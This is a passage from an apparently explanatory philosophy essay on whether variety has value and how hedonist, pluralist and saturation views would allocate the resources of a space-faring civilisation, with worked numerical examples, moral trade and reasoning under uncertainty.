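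A hedonist can say that the later ratings are mistaken, or that pleasant memories are a benefit of variety. Someone who believes in Moore's organic unities can say that listeners were judging the sequence as a whole, and that a whole may be better than the sum of its moments. The ratings don't favour either interpretation. People also don't always remember variety fondly. When participants in the experiments with gaps rated the music and photographs after the session, those who had planned more variety gave lower ratings.

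A more direct test would be to promise people equal enjoyment and equally happy memories from a varied and a repetitive sequence, then ask which they wanted. Rowland did something similar with the experience machine by stipulating that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Even a large majority for variety would show only what people prefer. Participants in these studies moved a slider between "I hated it" and "I loved it", or gave a number for their enjoyment. A hedonist can treat such ratings as a rough measure of value. Someone who thinks variety has final value believes it makes the whole better even if every rating stays the same, so no pattern of ratings could refute that view.

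### Choosing a whole life

Variety may matter more over a lifetime than over the few minutes spent hearing songs or looking at photographs. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate propose that a psychologically rich life is another kind of good life, besides the happy and the meaningful. It contains a variety of interesting experiences, not necessarily pleasant, that change a person's perspective.

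In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and Koo (2020) report whether people in nine countries would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. A happy life was the most common choice in every country, chosen by between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent of people, according to Scientific American. Between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent chose a meaningful life. Quartz reports that 17 per cent chose a rich life in Germany, 16 per cent in Japan, Korea and India, and 7 per cent in Singapore. Oishi and Westgate add that about a third of people say undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives richer.

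A substantial minority therefore seem willing to give up some happiness for richness. But a forced choice between lives shows only which one each person ranks first. Someone who picks the happy life may still want plenty of variety, and people who pick the rich life may expect to enjoy it. The researchers also didn't preregister the 2020 studies, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to their predictions and analyses beforehand.

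More recent work has examined whether richness is separate from happiness. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that best distinguished each kind of life in samples of 158 and 435 people. Satisfaction and a lack of regret marked the happy life in both samples. Grief was among the emotions that marked the rich life in both, along with passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* (2025) links richness to resilience and personal growth, but also to more physical symptoms and a tendency towards social isolation.

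Other results make the separation look less clear. An Italian study, *The psychologically rich life questionnaire*, found a correlation of 0.55 between richness and happiness, not far below the 0.62 between happiness and life satisfaction. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China* (Zhao, Davey and Wan, 2024), the answers of 1,794 high-school students fell into two groups instead of one.

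In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Kashdan describes an unpublished reanalysis of Oishi's original data in which the questions fell into four or five groups, with those about novelty in one and those about boredom in another. That would be awkward for a questionnaire meant to measure one thing, but it is less surprising on Bostrom's view, which separates how interesting a life is from whether anyone feels bored.

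Kashdan also discusses two of the critics' philosophical objections. The first is that if perspective-changing experiences are good in themselves however much they hurt, then starvation or the death of a loved one should be good for people as long as it changes how they see the world. A defender could answer that such events add something good to a life but take away far more. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that supporters move from the claim that some people value richness to the claim that everyone would benefit from it. Kashdan imagines a monk who has spent decades in one stone room, mostly content, and a friend of his own who keeps leaving good jobs and taking night buses. If the monk has thought carefully about what he wants, it isn't obvious that the friend's life would be better for him.

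The example also shows that variety within a life differs from variety across a world. Persuading every monk to travel would make each monk's life more varied, but it would also make people more alike, so the world as a whole might be less varied. Oishi asked people which life they would choose for themselves, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would want everyone else to choose it too.

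## What each view recommends for the long-term future

A civilisation that could settle other galaxies would have to decide how many lives to create and of what kinds. According to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. The table assumes that a civilisation controls all of them and that machines do the work. It shows what people would do if they were certain of one position and cared only about producing the best outcome.

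| Position | What they would put in most galaxies | What they would regard as waste |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of pleasure counts | The most efficient pleasant experience | Anything that yields less pleasure for the same resources |
| Some experiences are better in kind | The best kind of experience, perhaps in identical copies | Any amount of mild contentment |
| Art, knowledge and culture are good in themselves | Societies with knowledge, friendship and beauty | Bliss without any of these |
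| A good future needs many values, including novelty | Growing minds that go on learning | Repeating what has nothing left to teach |
| Variety adds value to the world | Many different kinds of good experience | More copies of a kind that is already very common |

A pluralist could end up recommending a surprisingly uniform universe. Forethought points out that if values add up, the best plan is to repeat whatever arrangement of matter produces the most value from the resources it uses. For a hedonist, that might be a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss, and for a pluralist, it might be a whole planet with a long history.

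Cohen recommended preserving what already exists. The galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so leaving the Sun and its planets alone would reduce a hedonist's total by only roughly one part in 10²². The hedonist would still count this as a loss, but would have little reason to oppose it.

### When variety becomes worth its cost

Someone who values variety need not make the world varied from the start. Suppose a civilisation has ten units of resources and can produce two kinds of experience, A and B. Each unit of resources yields 1.1 units of welfare if used for A and 1.0 if used for B. A kind of experience with x units of welfare adds Kx/(K + x) to the value of the world. This contribution has an upper limit of K and reaches half that limit when x equals K.

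| How welfare adds up | All ten units to A | Five units to each |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 11 | 10.5 |
| K = 1,000 | 10.88 | 10.45 |
| K = 1 | 0.92 | 1.68 |

With K = 1, a world with only A is worth 11/12, or 0.92, because A is almost saturated. The even split is worth 5.5/6.5 + 5/6, or 1.68. With K = 1,000, both kinds are still so rare that A's ten per cent advantage makes a world with only A better than the even split. The even split is better if K is below about 115.

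The civilisation should start making B when resources would add as much value there as in A. If A already contains a units of welfare, further resources put into A add value at a rate of 1.1/(1 + a/K)², and the first resources put into B add value at a rate of 1. The two rates are equal when a is about 4.9 per cent of K, so with K = 1,000 the civilisation should make only A until A contains about 49 units of welfare. If B were only half as efficient as A, the civilisation should wait until a reached about 41 per cent of K.

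The nine-cell model of the Saturation View used the same formula with K = 1, which is why variety mattered so soon. In the full theory, Forethought suggests that a kind might need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to its limit. If K were 10³⁶, a civilisation choosing between A and B should follow the hedonist's plan until A contained nearly 5 × 10³⁴ units of welfare. Whether it would reach that point depends on how many experiences its galaxies could support and how similar two experiences must be to count as the same kind.

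If it had enough resources, it would divide them almost equally between A and B. B would get about 51 per cent, because A needs fewer resources to reach the same level of welfare. A hedonist would still give everything to A.

### Why most views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close the future would come to the best one if people aimed at it no more seriously than they do today. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they call a future mostly-great if its value is over 0.5. They define these values by gambles, so a future is worth less than 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

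Common-sense utopia is an example used to test moral views. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can join many different groups and cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War and needless suffering have ended, and nature on Earth has recovered. Many people would call this nearly ideal, and few would risk extinction for an even chance of something better.

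On a linear view, the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, unless people elsewhere put the other galaxies to extremely good use. How well the resources are used matters too. If the best use of a star produces ten times as much value as an excellent use, putting every star in every galaxy to excellent use would achieve only a tenth of the possible value.

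Forethought thinks such large differences are likely. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Forethought admits he was probably exaggerating. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey is weak evidence about how much value a designed mind could produce from a given amount of energy, so the size of the difference remains a guess.

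A limit on total value would make a good future easier to achieve if a modest civilisation could get close to that limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so in practice the view is linear again.

A view that limits the value of the difference humanity makes avoids this problem but raises a question about how to count bad things. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, Common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and an equally large amount of bad is worth −0.5. A civilisation fills all 10²² stars with good lives except one, where life is terrible. If the view applies the limits to goods and bads separately and then adds the results, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5. The total is about 0.5, so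 the civilisation loses half the possible value because of one star in 10²².

The civilisation could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. The one terrible star would then hardly matter. But suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out several million galaxies of happiness, leaving a universe worth no more than extinction. Adding Common-sense utopia around a single star would make this universe mostly-great. Forethought finds this strange and concludes that, on most plausible views, only a narrow range of possible futures is mostly-great.

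The Saturation View makes the target narrow for another reason. In a follow-up to his draft, Forethought's MacAskill imagines a future of joyful and very diverse lives, all human or developed from human ones. Such a future could still miss most of the possible value if these lives cover only a small part of the range of possible lives and no alien or artificial forms of life cover the rest.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only about 0.034, and only one in a thousand futures scores above about 0.48.

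A single low score can ruin a future in this model. If four factors are at 0.9 and diversity is at 0.1, the average is 0.74 but the product is only about 0.066. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile requires this kind of dependence.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each factor could fall no lower than 0.5, the expected value would be 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. If all five factors always had the same score, perhaps because a wise society does well at everything, the expected value would be one-sixth, or about 0.17. A hedonist would not include diversity among the factors. The model shows how much one mistake could lower the value of the future if the factors multiply, but that assumption needs a separate argument.

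### Pleasure and rich experience together

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that people in a solved world could have both pleasure and rich experience. The Independent reports that he describes "five rings of defence" against the worry that life there would be futile. The first is pleasure, which he said in an interview for Clearer Thinking that people might stop dismissing if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. The second is experience texture, meaning the beauty, truth or goodness in which people take that pleasure. Some traditional pictures of heaven, in which the blessed contemplate God, combine the two.

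The third ring is activity worth doing for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves goals, such as climbing Everest, and ruling out easier ways of reaching them. The fifth is sociocultural entanglement, in which other people and shared traditions give someone a reason to act. For example, if Ana wants a gift that her brother has made by hand, and he wants to please her, he has to make it himself rather than have a robot make it.

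The goods in Bostrom's rings mostly don't conflict within a single life. Someone can feel bliss while reading, climbing or making a gift, especially if technology can separate pleasure from its usual causes. But Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against one another, so it is hard to tell whether rich experience would make up for a loss of meaning.

Combining rich experience with high reward may also preserve people better than pure bliss would. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suggests that almost everyone is unmoved by the idea of converting people into matter optimised for pleasure, partly because they expect to lose their identity. Raising a person's usual level of happiness seems to preserve most of her memories, values and preferences.

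Abundance could therefore remove much of the conflict between hedonists and pluralists over people who already exist, but not over which new minds to create. Suppose a blissful scholar feels as much pleasure as a mind that experiences only bliss, but needs four times the resources. Supporting ten billion such scholars would take a negligible share of 20 billion galaxies. But filling all the galaxies with scholars would produce only a quarter of the pleasure that filling them with the simpler minds would.

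Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that such conflicts will grow, because people who agree on practical improvements, such as better health, will eventually have to choose between more specific goods. Similarly, two people who start in the same place will still be close after each walks ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

### Trading between views

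People who disagree about value can still bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. In Forethought's example, most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority holds the total view and wants as much welfare as possible. If the minority gets all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

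The deal works because the majority's values take few resources to satisfy. Supporters of preservation could make a similar bargain with hedonists, since they care about particular places and hedonists don't. An advocate of variety who thinks K is enormous is harder to satisfy. With K = 1, ten units of resources divided between A and B achieve 84 per cent of the maximum value of 2. With K = 1,000, even the better plan achieves only about half a per cent of the maximum of 2,000. A larger K brings her closer to the hedonist at first, but it also means a small share of the galaxies won't satisfy her.

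When hedonists and pluralists both want as many galaxies as possible, they could fill them with what Forethought calls hybrid goods, such as beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose a hedonist and a pluralist each own one galaxy, and neither sees any value in the other's preferred use. If each uses her own galaxy as she prefers, each gets 1 unit of value by her own standard. If they fill both galaxies with a hybrid that is 80 per cent as good as possible by both standards, each gets 1.6. If the hybrid is only 45 per cent as good as possible, each gets 0.9, so they should use their galaxies separately.

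Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that trade between a hedonist and someone who values wisdom can at most double the value for each. Doubling requires a hybrid that is nearly perfect on both views. If bliss needs only very simple hardware and wisdom needs a lot of hardware, the hedonist will probably do better without trading.

People with similar values may gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is the most pleasant both want to use every star to produce the one they favour. Either hedonist might bargain more easily with an environmentalist who wants to protect a few beautiful nebulae.

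Bargaining can also go badly. Someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to create it unless a hedonist gave up some of her galaxies. Forethought warns that, on views that give great weight to bad things, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. A majority could also ban goods that only a minority prizes, perhaps including the best experiences.

### Variety as a shared good

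In his follow-up, Forethought's MacAskill suggests that a world could become uniform even if everyone in it valued variety. If people all try to make their own lives as good as possible, they may all choose the same life. They might all prefer a world where groups lived very differently from one another, but no individual would have much reason to be the first to change. MacAskill calls variety a possible moral public good, something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to provide alone.

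Suppose a million people can each choose a painter's life, which is worth 100 to the person who lives it, or one of many unusual lives, which are worth 99. Each unusual life also adds variety that every one of the million values at 0.001. If only one person chooses an unusual life, she loses 1 and gains 0.001. If everyone does, each person loses 1 and gains 1,000. Even if the unusual lives added only a hundredth as much variety on average, each person would still gain 10 for the 1 they lost.

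Everyone would still prefer to be a painter while others provided the variety. Forethought considers this free-rider problem hard to solve by voluntary agreement. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If it takes effect when 90 per cent sign, each person can hope that enough others will sign without her. People who can redesign their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about the good so that nobody asks them to contribute.

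Forethought favours governments that can tax people to pay for goods they widely value. To preserve variety, such a government might support uncommon ways of life without forcing anyone into them. Forethought isn't sure that cheaper public goods would change behaviour, because people today often give a fixed share of their income to good causes even after learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar.

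This argument supports cooperating on shared values, which need not include variety. In Forethought's main example, each of a million people owns a distant galaxy and values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up 1,000 units of value by her own measure and gets 1,000,000. Forethought suggests that the shared good could be hedonium. If everyone valued pleasure slightly, cooperation could produce a monoculture that none of them would have created alone.

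The number of people with power matters too. A single ruler who felt the same way would spend everything on simulations of himself, because he would have nobody to share the cost with. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that if power is concentrated, fewer value systems will probably shape the future, leaving fewer opportunities for moral trade.

### What hedging costs

A civilisation whose members all agreed might still be unsure which view is right, and could divide its galaxies according to how likely it thought each view was. Hedonists can object that this would waste a great deal. Forethought describes their worry that a future of striving, friendship and understanding could use up resources that would have supported far more pleasure. If hedonism is true and ten views get equal shares, nine-tenths of the galaxies go to something less valuable.

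Dividing resources can also be a mistake for someone who isn't sure that hedonism is true. Suppose a civilisation gives hedonism a 60 per cent chance of being right and a linear form of pluralism 40 per cent, and treats full success on either view as equally important. Suppose also that the best use of a galaxy on one view is worthless on the other. If the civilisation turns every galaxy into hedonium, it can expect 60 per cent of the possible value. If it uses 60 per cent of the galaxies for hedonium and 40 per cent for what pluralism recommends, it can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent.

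The pluralist can reply that spending everything on hedonium leaves a 40 per cent chance of losing almost everything that matters. The other galaxies are wasted only if hedonism is true, and the civilisation doesn't know whether it is. If the civilisation were 60 per cent confident in pluralism, by the same reasoning it should make no hedonium at all. This is a fair reply to the charge of waste, but it doesn't make dividing the galaxies better on average. To defend the division, the pluralist must also argue that a civilisation should avoid such large risks or that each view has a claim to some share.

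The pluralist can answer the hedonist much better if her values take few resources to satisfy. Suppose one per cent of the galaxies would provide 99 per cent of what she wants. If the civilisation gives her that one per cent and the hedonist the rest, it can expect 99 per cent of the possible value whichever view is true. The hedonist can then complain only about losing one per cent. The complaint is stronger against a pluralist who wants every galaxy, and against an advocate of variety who thinks K is huge.

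All these calculations assume that the best future according to one view matters as much as the best future according to the other. Forethought shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose someone divides her confidence equally among a linear view and two views that put an upper limit on value. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.533. She should then prefer a 54 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to Common-sense utopia for certain.

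She gets this result by giving the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under her method, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices whose effects had not changed, which seems absurd. Forethought finds other methods more plausible, and these give linear views more influence over how to use a large future. This helps a linear pluralist as much as it helps the hedonist.

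### Commitments that nobody can undo

A civilisation that expects to learn more about value has a reason to wait. Suppose it is again 60 per cent confident in hedonism, and the wrong choice would produce no value. If it commits all its resources to hedonism now, it expects 60 per cent of the possible value. If it first uses one per cent of its resources on reflection, and this raises its chance of choosing correctly to 80 per cent, it expects 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79 per cent. If the reflection doesn't improve its chances, it still expects 59.4 per cent.

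Reflection might not lead people to agree. Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral truths, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same view. But reflection could still reveal factual mistakes, such as the belief that a particular computer is conscious when it isn't.

The period when a civilisation first settles space may be especially important, because people could then claim almost all the resources that will ever be available. If whoever arrives first keeps each galaxy, a few people could decide how to use most of them. If everyone gets an equal share but can't easily trade, many galaxies could go to people who have no use for them. Forethought doubts that any allocation would be safe on every view. Leaving most of space as a nature reserve, for example, would please some environmentalists but lose nearly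 all the possible value on views on which creating new lives is good.

Someone who accepts the Saturation View also has a reason not to plan everything at the start. Cosmos Institute criticises MacAskill's theory for relying on a fixed map of experiences that he adjusts to fit present moral intuitions. It compares this to a style of thinking that the philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking. MacAskill could accept that the first map will probably be wrong. A civilisation could then leave some galaxies unused until people discover kinds of experience that nobody can yet describe.

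A civilisation that kept its languages, species and works of art could still build hedonium later, but if it destroyed them to make room for hedonium, it might never get them back. Waiting also wastes energy, because stars go on burning fuel that nobody will be able to use later, and a hedonist would count that energy as lost pleasure. She could much more easily accept leaving one star in 10²² alone than leaving 20 billion galaxies unused for a million years.
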